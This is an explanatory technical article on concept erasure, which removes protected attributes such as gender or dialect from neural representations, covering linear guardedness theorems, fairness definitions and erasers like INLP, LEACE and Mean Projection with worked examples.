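# Concept erasure and linear guarding of protected attributes

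## Erasing a concept from a representation

Concept erasure is a family of machine-learning methods that edit a model's numerical representations of its inputs to remove a chosen property, or concept. The concept might be the gender of the person a text describes, the dialect of the text's author, or a word's part of speech. Researchers use these methods to keep attributes such as gender or race out of automated decisions and shared data, and to test whether a model depends on a concept by removing it.

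### Gender in a biography

An automated recruiting system might predict a person's profession from a short biography. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. A classifier has to predict the occupation from everything after the opening sentence. In the paper's invented example, it should predict "nurse" for Nancy Lee, who graduated with honours in 1998 and has long worked in weight-loss surgery and patient support.

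This process uses no gender field, but the text contains words such as "she" and "Nancy". De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". They then trained a separate classifier to predict gender from the remaining text, using a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations so that occupation gave no clue to gender. A version that used only which words occur was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Part of this accuracy came from words like "husband" and "mother", and too many other words correlated with gender to delete them all.

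The leftover signal matters because it can affect the classifier's decisions. When names and pronouns were included, the simplest occupation classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a difference called the true positive rate (TPR) gap. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified. Deleting the explicit markers narrowed such gaps but did not close them.

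Larger language models encode gender far more clearly. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) fed the biographies to BERT, a widely used language model, and predicted gender from its output vectors with 99.3% accuracy. Accuracy was still 96.9% after they trained BERT further to predict only profession. Always guessing the more common gender would be 53.5% accurate.

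### Vectors, probes and projections

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the list a layer produces for a given input is called a representation, written X. In BERT, a representation contains hundreds of numbers. The last step is often a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A probe, like the one that scored 99.3% above, is a classifier that a researcher trains on representations to test whether it can predict a concept, written Z, from them.

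Suppose each representation has two numbers, so that every biography is a point on graph paper. The women's biographies form a cloud with mean (3, 2), and the men's form a cloud with mean (1, 2). The vertical line x = 2 separates the clouds fairly well, and a linear probe will learn a boundary close to it.

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If Z is 1 for women and 0 for men, and p is the share of women, the covariance between a coordinate and Z is p(1 − p) times the difference between the group means on that coordinate, so it is zero exactly when the means are equal. With equal numbers of men and women, the covariance is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for the horizontal coordinate and zero for the vertical one.

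Sliding every point horizontally onto the vertical axis moves (3.4, 1.7) to (0, 1.7). Both groups now have the mean (0, 2), and the covariance with gender is zero. This is a projection, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once (P² = P). It is orthogonal because each point moves at right angles to the axis and lands on the nearest spot. Sliding the points horizontally onto a tilted line instead would be an oblique projection, and the two means would still coincide because they start at the same height. In a real representation, a subspace with hundreds of dimensions takes the place of the line, and the projection flattens one or more directions.

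If nurses tended to lie to the right of surgeons in this picture, the slide would have destroyed information about profession as well as gender. The groups can still be distinguishable when their means are equal. If the women's points ended up at the two ends of the axis and the men's in the middle, a rule based on distance from the centre would recover gender perfectly.

An eraser is a function r applied to representations X to remove information about a concept. Ravfogel and colleagues require that the edited vectors r(X) not predict the concept and that they preserve as much of the other information in X as possible. Without the second requirement, the problem is trivial, because replacing every vector with zero erases everything.

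### Why anyone would erase a concept

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject "fairness through unawareness", the practice of leaving a protected attribute out of the input to keep it out of the decision, because other features encode the attribute redundantly. Text contains many such features. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, recovered the race, gender and age of Twitter users from the hidden layers of networks trained only for unrelated tasks, such as predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user.

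Erasure acts later, inside the model. A classification network is essentially an encoder that produces a representation and a linear layer that turns it into a decision. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train such a network for its main task, fit an eraser to the encoder's output, freeze the encoder, and retrain the linear layer on the edited vectors. They reason that if a linear classifier cannot detect gender in those vectors, the linear layer cannot use it either. They warn that a nonlinear classifier in the same place could still exploit the attribute.

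In the decision setting, the builder chooses what comes after the eraser, but whoever releases data cannot control what others do with it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies hospitals that share representations of chest X-rays instead of the images, so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The same vectors can reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, and hence a past invasive treatment that is not part of the authorised diagnosis. A participating hospital that knows which of its own patients had tubes could train an attacker, which is a probe of any kind that works on the erased vectors, and apply it to everyone else's. No eraser can prevent all such inference, because chest tubes and the diagnosis are so strongly associated that the diagnosis alone supports a fair guess about the tube. He, Li and colleagues call this imputation,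 and they count as leakage only what the vectors add to it.

Erasure can also help test whether a model uses the information it represents. A probe that reads part of speech from a language model's hidden layer shows that the information is present there, but not whether later layers use it. Elazar and colleagues (2021) introduced amnesic probing to test this. They erase part of speech from a layer, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts words. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a method that changes the representation less, because they were concerned that erasure can damage other information too. Such damage lowers accuracy somewhat in fairness work, but it makes this test unreliable because the drop in performance may come from losing something other than part of speech.

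### Fair and invariant representations

The goal of removing one attribute from a representation while keeping the other information is older than most of these erasure methods. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) proposed that an impartial party convert people's records into a sanitised form, which vendors could then use to build any classifiers they want. Their method represents each person by their probabilities of belonging to various prototypes, with nearer prototypes more probable. Training reduces a weighted sum of three quantities: the difference between the groups' average probabilities for each prototype, the error in reconstructing the original record, and the error in predicting the outcome.

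On census data with gender as the protected attribute, no prototype's average probability differed between the sexes by more than 0.0027. Zemel and colleagues then reused the representation to predict age, a task it was not trained on. Accuracy fell by less than 7%, and the gap between the sexes in the rate of positive classifications shrank by more than 97%. But equal average probabilities are only equal group means, so they constrain a vendor who uses a linear classifier, as the paper's derivation assumes, but not one who uses a more flexible classifier.

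A parallel line of work erased concepts to improve accuracy on new data rather than fairness. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted image classifiers that learn from one kind of picture, such as labelled synthetic images, and work on another, such as unlabelled photographs. To erase the domain, meaning the kind of picture, from the representation, they trained a domain classifier to tell the two kinds apart while training the encoder to make them harder to distinguish. They did this with gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the domain classifier's training signal before it reaches the encoder.

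Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied this adversarial training to gender and race, noting that the groups can be treated as domains. They traced the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. In their system, an adversary is trained to predict the protected attribute from the representation, and the encoder learns to prevent this while still supporting reconstruction and the main task. They also used the method to remove surnames printed on photographs of faces, so their paper already included both protective uses of erasure. They argue that if no classifier of a certain kind can tell the groups apart, a decision-maker of that kind cannot select them at different rates. But this requires the best possible adversary, and they concede that training one to its optimum at every step is unrealistic. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning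 Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, extended the approach to third parties whose aims are unknown, and matched different adversarial objectives to different definitions of fairness.

All of these methods train an encoder with the concept's removal among its goals. Post-hoc erasers instead apply a function to finished vectors. Post-hoc erasure takes less compute, needs no access to the original training, and works on vectors that someone else produced. Training lets the encoder reorganise what it stores, but practitioners find adversarial training notoriously unstable. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) traces post-hoc methods from the word-vector projections of Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016, through the linear erasers INLP, R-LACE and LEACE, to recent nonlinear methods. Protection against every possible attacker has not yet been achieved. *Obliviator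 Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) starts from the observation that existing erasers are still vulnerable to nonlinear attackers.

### Two definitions of a fair decision

Whether erasing an attribute makes a decision fair depends on the definition of fairness. Write Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the decision, with 1 for "qualified" and "accepted". Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates in both groups:

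P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1).

Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

The two differ whenever the groups have different shares of qualified people. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 60 are qualified in group A but only 30 in group B.

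| Rule | Group | Qualified accepted | Unqualified accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept exactly the qualified | A | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 of 100 |
| | B | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 30 of 100 |
| Accept 45 from each group | A | 45 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 45 of 100 |
| | B | 30 of 30 | 15 of 70 | 45 of 100 |
| Accept 80% of the qualified, 10% of the rest | A | 48 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 52 of 100 |
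| | B | 24 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 31 of 100 |

Accepting 45 from each group satisfies demographic parity but violates equalised odds, because it turns away a quarter of A's qualified applicants and none of B's. The other two rules satisfy equalised odds but violate parity, and one of them makes no mistakes. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it forbids even a perfect predictor, and because an employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Their objection is strong when Y records a fact, such as whether a borrower repaid, but weaker when Y is a past human judgement, because, as Zemel and colleagues point out, systems trained on historical decisions inherit the biases in those decisions. Official practice also gives parity some support. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes parity as a stricter relative of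 the US "four-fifths rule", which requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. The perfect predictor in the table fails this rule, because one group's selection rate is 50% of the other's.

Erasing a concept from a whole population pushes predictions towards demographic parity. Once both groups have the same mean representation, any linear score has the same average in each, but the shares above a particular threshold may still differ. Equalised odds instead requires erasing the concept within each true outcome, such as among nurses and among surgeons. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of obliviousness does not in general ensure equalised odds.

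### Data and kinds of evidence

Many of the experiments use the *Bias in Bios* biographies or DIAL, a corpus of tweets. DIAL comes from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), in which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor matched 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users to census figures for the neighbourhoods they came from, and fitted a model that estimates how far a message's language aligns with African-American English. Erasure researchers use that estimate as a proxy for the author's race, though Blodgett and colleagues caution that not all African Americans speak the dialect and not all its speakers are African American. The labels in both datasets come at least partly from the text itself, through pronouns in the biographies and dialect in the tweets, so the attribute is easier to detect than one recorded independently of the text.

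Evidence about erasers comes in five kinds, and each answers a different question.

- A proof can settle whether any predictor of a stated type could beat a constant guess. The main result of this kind concerns linear guardedness, the condition that no linear predictor of the concept has lower expected convex loss (a standard class of penalties for error) than the best constant guess. An eraser meets the condition exactly only on the data used to fit it, so He and colleagues note that a linear probe's failure there says nothing about new data.
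- An attack asks whether a particular classifier can recover the concept after erasure. Success demonstrates leakage, while failure may only mean a weak attacker. Elazar and Goldberg watched an adversary fall to 49.0% accuracy during training, then trained a fresh attacker of the same design on the same vectors and got 56.0%.
- Controlled experiments set the correlation between concept and task by hand, for instance by making 70% of the happy tweets African-American English. They can show how an eraser's benefits and costs change as the two become harder to separate.
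- Measurements of downstream decisions test whether people in different groups fare more equally once a classifier works from erased vectors.
- Interventions in a running language model ask whether its behaviour depends on the concept. They need a comparison with equally large but arbitrary edits, because almost any interference with a network makes it perform worse.

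## What is proved about linear guardedness

To prove that no linear predictor can recover a concept, researchers must define exactly what it means for a predictor to fail. They have used three definitions, based on accuracy, information and convex losses.

### Three definitions of failure

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues call a set of vectors linearly guarded if no linear classifier predicts the concept more accurately than a rule that always guesses the most common label.

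This definition is easy to check against a trained probe, but it doesn't account for the probe's confidence. Suppose 10% of patients have had a chest tube, and the vectors separate patients into two equal groups with rates of 1% and 19%. "No tube" is still the best guess for every patient, so accuracy stays at 90%, the same as without the vectors. But an attacker learns that patients in the second group are 19 times as likely to have had a tube as those in the first.

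Haghighatkhah, Meulemans and colleagues (2021), in *Obstructing Classification via Projection*, use a weaker criterion, counting a property as hard to classify once no flat boundary separates the two groups perfectly. One misplaced point in a million is enough to meet this criterion, so an attacker may still be right almost every time. They prove that if several properties are perfectly separable and every combination of labels occurs in the data, a single projection can remove perfect separability for one property and keep it for the others.

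To account for confidence, *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines failure in terms of information. If a predictor gives probability q to something that then happens, its surprise is −log₂ q bits, which is 0 bits for a certainty, 1 bit for a coin toss, and about 3.3 bits for a one-in-ten event. The entropy of a concept, H(Z), is the average surprise of a predictor that gives each label a probability equal to its frequency. It is 1 bit for an evenly split attribute and 0.47 bits for the chest tubes. Mutual information is how much the average surprise falls when the predictor also makes the best possible use of the representation.

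"The best possible use" can be unrealistic. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who cannot. Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the predictor to a chosen family, V. They write H_V(Z) for the lowest average surprise that the family can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Z | X) for the lowest it can achieve with X. The difference is the V-information:

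I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X).

The family V must include predictors that ignore X, which ensures that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell take V to be the log-linear models, which compute linear scores and convert them into probabilities, as logistic regression does. They call a representation ε-guarded if its V-information about the concept is below ε. The representation in the patient example is not ε-guarded for any ε up to 0.08 bits, because knowing a patient's group removes 0.08 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

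Xu and colleagues show that processing a representation can increase its V-information about a concept, because V-information restricts the predictor. Processing cannot increase mutual information, a rule called the data processing inequality. Decrypting a message, for example, makes its contents usable without adding anything to them. Similarly, a model that works on erased vectors might make gender readable to a linear predictor that could not recover it from the vectors themselves.

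*LEACE*, by Belrose and colleagues, defines linear guardedness using every convex loss. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their two penalties. Cross-entropy loss (also called surprise), squared error and the loss that trains support vector machines are all convex. Under this definition, a representation is linearly guarded if no linear predictor b + Wx has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction under any convex loss. The definition does not cover accuracy, because the share of wrong answers jumps when a score crosses the threshold and so is not a convex loss.

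### Why equal means are enough

Belrose and colleagues prove that five conditions are equivalent, provided that every class has a non-zero probability:

1. Under every convex loss, the representation is among the worst possible ones for predicting the concept linearly.
2. No linear predictor beats the best constant prediction under any convex loss.
3. Every class has the same mean representation.
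4. Every component of the representation has zero covariance with every component of the label.
5. Every linear predictor has the same average output in every class.

Conditions 1 and 2 are equivalent because no representation is worse for a predictor than one that never varies, such as a list of zeros. Such a representation allows only constant predictions, and a predictor can make those from any representation by ignoring its input.

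The central result is the equivalence of conditions 2 and 3. To go from equal means to guardedness, take any linear predictor and any convex loss L, and consider only the inputs in class z. Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity to averages of any number of predictions, implies that

E[L(b + WX, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(b + W E[X | Z = z], z).

In other words, the predictor would do at least as well if every vector in the class were replaced by the class mean. If all the class means equal the overall mean, the right-hand side is L(b + W E[X], z). The prediction b + W E[X] is then the same for every class, so averaging over the classes gives the loss of a constant predictor. Therefore, for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

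For the other direction, a single loss is enough. Suppose the concept has two values, with Z = 1 for a share p of the inputs, and a logistic regression assigns Z = 1 the probability σ(b + w·x), where σ is the logistic function. The slope of its cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights w is

E[(σ(b + w·X) − Z) X].

The best constant predictor has w = 0 and σ(b) = p, where the slope of the loss with respect to w is p E[X] − E[ZX]. If no other weights can lower the loss, this slope must be zero. Since E[ZX] = p E[X | Z = 1], the group with Z = 1 must then have the same mean as the whole population, and so must the other group. *LEACE* proves this for any number of classes and any loss, including cross-entropy, whose slopes meet a few conditions.

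The slope in this proof is also minus the covariance between the representation and the concept, so the covariance points in the direction in which an attacker would first adjust its weights. With more than two classes, Belrose and colleagues write each label as a list of zeros with a 1 in the position of the true class. The covariance between component i of the representation and entry j of the label is then

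Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) × (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i]),

which is zero exactly when class j has the same mean as the whole population on that component. These numbers make up the cross-covariance matrix. *MidSteer* (2026), which designs edits for steering generative models, uses the same equivalence to treat erasure as a problem of controlling covariance. An eraser that multiplies every vector by a matrix P also multiplies the cross-covariance matrix by P, so it has to make that product zero, and LEACE is the smallest edit that does so.

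Condition 5 follows because the average output of a linear predictor is its output at the average input. Belrose and colleagues call this condition statistical parity, though it concerns average scores, not acceptance rates.

The theorem makes it possible to check linear guardedness by comparing averages instead of testing infinitely many predictors and losses. It also means that if the best possible logistic regression does no better than a constant prediction, then no linear predictor does better than a constant under any other convex loss.

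The same reasoning extends to polynomial predictors. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) proves that a predictor built from polynomials of degree N cannot beat a constant if the classes have the same moments up to order N. The converse holds for cross-entropy. Moments are averages of products of components, so order 1 covers the means and order 2 adds the variances and covariances.

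Quirke and Belrose also derived an eraser that makes the means and covariances of all classes equal, and applied it to an image dataset. Because it transforms each class differently, it can leave new traces of the class in higher moments. Two modern types of image network learned slowly on the edited images for about 16 passes through the data. Their loss then dropped sharply and ended lower than that of networks trained on the original images. An eraser that is guaranteed to work against one family of predictors can therefore leak more information about the class to another.

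Only full statistical independence between a representation and a concept prevents every predictor from recovering information about the concept. The guarantees in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* apply to representations that meet this condition, but training on a finite sample may not produce one.

### Guarded on one definition and exposed on another

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell illustrate the difference between accuracy and information with a model that always gives the correct label a probability only slightly above one half. If that probability is 0.51, the model is always right, yet its average surprisal is 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss. V-information, however, depends on the best model in the family. If a log-linear model separates the groups perfectly, multiplying its weights by a large number brings its surprisal close to zero, so the family's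 V-information would be the full bit.

On a lopsided distribution, a threshold rule can be accurate even though logistic regression cannot beat a constant, however large its weights. Suppose there are equally many men and women, and the representation is a single number. Every man has the value 0. Of the women, 99% have the value −1 and 1% have the value 99, so their mean is also 0. By the theorem, no linear predictor can beat a constant under any convex loss. Yet the rule "negative means woman" is right 99.5% of the time. Logistic regression cannot use this rule to lower its loss because its penalty grows with the size of a mistake. Any weight that lowers the loss a little for each woman in the 99% raises it about 99 times as much for each woman in the other 1%.

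| Data | Majority accuracy | Best linear accuracy | V-information for log-linear models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tubes in 1% and 19% of two equal groups | 90% | 90% | 0.08 bits |
| Women at −1 (99%) and 99 (1%), all men at 0 | 50% | 99.5% | 0 bits |

The same data illustrate a warning from He and colleagues that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the means are equal. A random man has a higher value than a random woman 99% of the time. But a logistic probe trained to its optimum on these data would give everyone the same score, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5 and an audit based on it would miss the difference. Real representations are unlikely to be this skewed, but equal means alone do not rule it out.

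### Four clusters and a four-way choice

A more symmetrical example shows what can go wrong after erasure. Equal numbers of biographies lie at the points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The women's biographies are at the first two points, where the coordinates have the same sign, and the men's are at the other two, where the signs differ. Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so gender is linearly guarded in the convex-loss sense.

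This arrangement is the classic XOR problem. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) recounts Minsky and Papert's observation that no linear classifier can separate the two groups. Suppose a linear score w·x + b were positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative at the other two points. The scores in each pair sum to 2b, so 2b would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A linear rule can still classify three of the four clusters correctly. The rule "woman if x₁ + x₂ > 1" misclassifies only the women at (−1, −1), for an accuracy of 75%.

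Suppose each quadrant corresponds to a profession, and someone trains a classifier to choose among the four. The classifier computes one linear score per profession and picks the highest. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell use the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), all multiplied by a positive number α. For a biography at (1, 1), the four scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the correct quadrant a probability of 0.78 when α is 1 and over 0.99 when α is 3.

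The predicted profession now reveals the person's gender completely, since two of the professions are predicted only for women and the other two only for men. A second linear model given only the predicted profession can therefore recover gender. Each of the four scores still has the same average for men and women. The leak comes from picking the highest score, which is not a linear operation.

### Leakage through a later classifier

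The example exposes an error in *Null It Out*, where Ravfogel and colleagues argued that a linear layer cannot use gender if no linear classifier can detect it. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell point out that this is true of the layer's scores but not of the label chosen from them. They prove different results for classifiers with two labels and for those with more.

For binary linear classifiers, the proved bound on leakage covers only a simplified kind of attacker, the "discretised" log-linear model, which may output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ. If no such model can extract ε bits about the concept from the guarded vectors, then none can extract ε bits about it from the answers of a binary linear classifier trained on those vectors.

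The proof relies on the fact that an attacker can only repeat, reverse or ignore the downstream classifier's yes-or-no answer, which indicates which side of a flat boundary a vector lies on. Each of these strategies amounts to a discretised linear model applied to the vectors themselves, so the attacker gains nothing from the classifier that it could not have obtained directly from the vectors.

The simplification matters more than it may seem. A discretised model is equally confident about every input, so its loss depends only on how often it is right. For δ above one half, the V-information for this family is

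(best linear accuracy − majority accuracy) × log₂(δ / (1 − δ)).

The theorem therefore assumes a condition very close to the accuracy definition of guardedness, and equal means do not guarantee this condition. In the four-cluster example, a binary classifier could output "yes" when x₁ + x₂ > 1 and "no" otherwise. Everyone classified "yes" would be a woman, and two thirds of those classified "no" would be men. The output carries 0.31 of the 1 bit of information about gender, even though ordinary log-linear models can extract none from the vectors. This is consistent with the theorem because the vectors do not meet its assumption, since a discretised model can reach 75% accuracy on them.

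A companion result is stated directly in terms of accuracy. If the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier predicts the group with an accuracy above 1/2 + ε, then any binary linear classifier's rates of positive predictions in the two groups differ by at most 2ε. If a linear hiring classifier accepted men more often than women by a larger margin, the rule "accepted means man" would itself predict gender with an accuracy above 1/2 + ε. For example, if no linear classifier can predict gender with more than 52% accuracy, acceptance rates cannot differ by more than 4 percentage points. This holds however unevenly gender is distributed within each profession, but it limits only violations of demographic parity, not of equalised odds.

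With more than two answers, however, a linear classifier can reveal the concept almost completely, even if the vectors are guarded. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove this for a classifier with K answers when flat boundaries divide the space into K regions and everyone in the same region has the same value of the concept, as in the four quadrants. As in the example, they give each region a weight vector that records its side of every boundary, then scale up the weights until the classifier always picks the right region. If the concept is evenly split, the leak approaches one full bit.

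The theorem shows that a leaky classifier exists, but not that training for an ordinary task would produce one. Real data also may not fall into such neat regions.

### The biography experiment

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell returned to the *Bias in Bios* biographies to test how closely real data match the theorems. They reduced BERT's vectors to 256 dimensions and removed gender with R-LACE, which searches for a projection on which linear probes do badly. Log-linear probes trained afterwards were less than two percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common gender.

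They then compared two kinds of downstream classifier by training a second model to predict gender from each classifier's labels. Ordinary classifiers each learned to tell two professions apart, such as physicians from nurses or journalists from surgeons, for 15 randomly chosen pairs. Adversarial classifiers instead learned whichever labelling of the biographies best helped the second model predict gender, which gave an estimate of the worst case.

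With two labels, the ordinary profession classifiers leaked little about gender. The adversarial ones leaked more, but less than a probe could extract from the original vectors. Under the binary theorem, perfectly guarded vectors would leak almost nothing, so Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell attribute the observed leakage to the eraser's projection, which did not generalise perfectly to the held-out biographies.

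In the multiclass test, the adversarial classifiers could use up to 64 labels, but only 4 to 8 were enough to recover gender almost perfectly. These BERT vectors had already passed a linear test, so the problem in the four-cluster example also occurs in BERT.

The practical importance of this is less clear. An adversarial classifier with eight labels, followed by a model that predicts gender from them, is in effect a small neural network trained to find gender. Its success is good evidence that the erased vectors still contain gender in a nonlinear form. But the multiclass results cover only these adversarial labellings, so they don't show how much gender information an ordinary classifier choosing among 28 professions would leak. That depends on whether the boundaries between professions line up with gender. Some overlap is plausible where men and women cluster in different jobs, but it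 would have to be measured for each classifier.

### From a distribution to a dataset

These theorems all concern a given distribution of representations and labels, but an eraser makes the class means exactly equal only in the data used to fit it. The means will differ slightly in new data, which may help a linear attacker predict the protected attribute.

Statistical theory can limit the size of that gain. Xu and colleagues prove that V-information measured on a sample is probably close to its true value when the family of predictors is simple enough. For linear predictors, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. Mutual information, by contrast, is hard to estimate for vectors with many dimensions. But the bound assumes that the representation was fixed before the sample was drawn. An eraser fitted to the sample has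 adapted to its quirks, so a measurement on the same data will be too favourable. Measuring on fresh data avoids this problem. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell leave precise guarantees for guardedness on finite datasets to future work.

A proof that a whole population is linearly guarded also does not apply to its subgroups. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues note that a dataset can be guarded for gender while the nurses in it are not. If female nurses lie to the right of male nurses and female surgeons to the left of male surgeons, the differences can cancel in the overall means. An attacker who knows that someone is a nurse could still predict their gender with a linear probe.

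## Erasers that search for the concept's directions

Belrose and colleagues published the theorem about equal class means in 2023, slightly after most of the linear erasers it explains. Without it, earlier researchers had to find for themselves which directions in a representation carry a concept. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked gender directions by hand, using word pairs such as "he" and "she". Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and R-LACE find the directions by training classifiers, while Mean Projection, Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL) and Fair PCA compute them from averages. All five methods need vectors labelled with the concept and remove it with an orthogonal projection.

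### Iterative nullspace projection

A linear classifier with weights w depends on a vector x only through the score w·x. If every vector is flattened along w, they all get the same score and the classifier becomes useless. The flattened vectors lie in the classifier's nullspace, which is the set of vectors with w·x = 0. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues turn this into a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the current vectors.
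2. From its weights w, compute P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw), the orthogonal projection onto its nullspace.
3. Replace every vector x with Px, and go back to step 1 with a new classifier.

The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or when a new classifier can no longer beat the majority guess.

One round is rarely enough, because several directions usually encode the concept and a classifier can predict it well without using all of them. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a single round on BERT's vectors for the biographies lowered the accuracy of predicting gender only from 99.32% to 98.98%. After 100 rounds, accuracy was 53.21%, about the same as always guessing the more common gender.

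Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones. To see why, suppose the second classifier's weights start at zero and gradient descent trains them on a convex loss. Each training example changes the weights by a multiple of its own vector. All of these vectors now lie in the nullspace of the first classifier, and so does any sum of their multiples. The second weight vector w₂ therefore satisfies w₁·w₂ = 0. If both weight vectors have length 1, the combined projection is

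P₂P₁ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ,

which is the same in either order and is itself a projection, onto the vectors that both classifiers score as zero.

Multiplying many projection matrices accumulates rounding errors, and the product may not be a valid projection if the classifiers' directions are not exactly at right angles, which can happen when training does not start from zero weights. Ravfogel and colleagues avoid both problems with a formula from Adi Ben-Israel. For each round they store the matrix Rᵢ = wᵢwᵢᵀ/(wᵢᵀwᵢ), which picks out the part of a vector along wᵢ. They add these matrices into a sum S and project the original vectors onto the nullspace of S. This works because vᵀSv is a sum of squares, one for each classifier, so it is zero only if every classifier gives v a score of zero.

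For a binary concept, each round of INLP removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds on word vectors and 300 on BERT's 768-dimensional biography vectors. A classifier for K classes has K weight vectors, so a round can remove up to K dimensions. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues applied INLP to 18 parts of speech. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still predict the part of speech better than always guessing the most common one.

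Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a limit on how much each round can shrink the distance between two vectors. If w has length 1, the distance between x and x′ shrinks by at most |w·x − w·x′|, the difference between their scores. Two words that the classifier rates as equally male therefore stay the same distance apart. But the limit applies to each round separately, so the losses can add up over hundreds of rounds.

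By the equal-means theorem, INLP has finished once the span of the directions it has removed contains every difference between class means. INLP is not guaranteed to reach this point within a particular number of rounds, and Ravfogel and colleagues concede that their choice of number was somewhat arbitrary. They also suggest a variant for fairness within professions, which trains each round's classifier on the members of one randomly chosen profession. This pushes the vectors towards being guarded within each profession, such as among nurses or among surgeons, but does not guarantee it.

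### Mean Projection

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) replace the trained classifier with a subtraction. They take the difference between the two class means, w = μ₁ − μ₀, and remove that direction from every vector:

x ↦ x − (w·x / w·w) w.

After this single step the two means are equal, so the vectors are linearly guarded on the data used to fit the projection.

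A small example shows how this direction can differ from a classifier's. Suppose three women's biographies are at (1, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 4), and three men's are at (−1, 0), (−1, −2) and (−1, −4). INLP often uses a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary in the middle of the widest gap between the groups. The widest gap here is between the vertical lines x = −1 and x = 1, so the boundary is x = 0 and the weights are w = (1, 0). Least-squares regression gives the same direction, because the horizontal coordinate equals the label when women are coded as 1 and men as −1.

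The group means are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so their difference is (2, 4), which slopes steeply upwards.

| Group | Original point | After INLP round 1 | After INLP round 2 | After Mean Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.4) |
| | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| | (1, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.4) |
| Men | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.4) |
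| | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| | (−1, −4) | (0, −4) | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.4) |

INLP's first round removes the horizontal coordinate. The rule "woman if the height is above 1" still classifies five of the six points correctly, so INLP needs a second round. The only remaining direction is vertical, and removing it sends every point to the origin, which destroys all the information in the vectors.

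The dot product of the point (1, 4) with (2, 4) is 18, and that of (2, 4) with itself is 20, so Mean Projection subtracts 0.9 × (2, 4) = (1.8, 3.6) and leaves (−0.8, 0.4). After the same calculation for every point, the women and men occupy the same three positions, and the data keep one dimension. No classifier, linear or nonlinear, can tell the two groups apart. They overlap exactly because the example is symmetric; in general, Mean Projection makes only the means equal.

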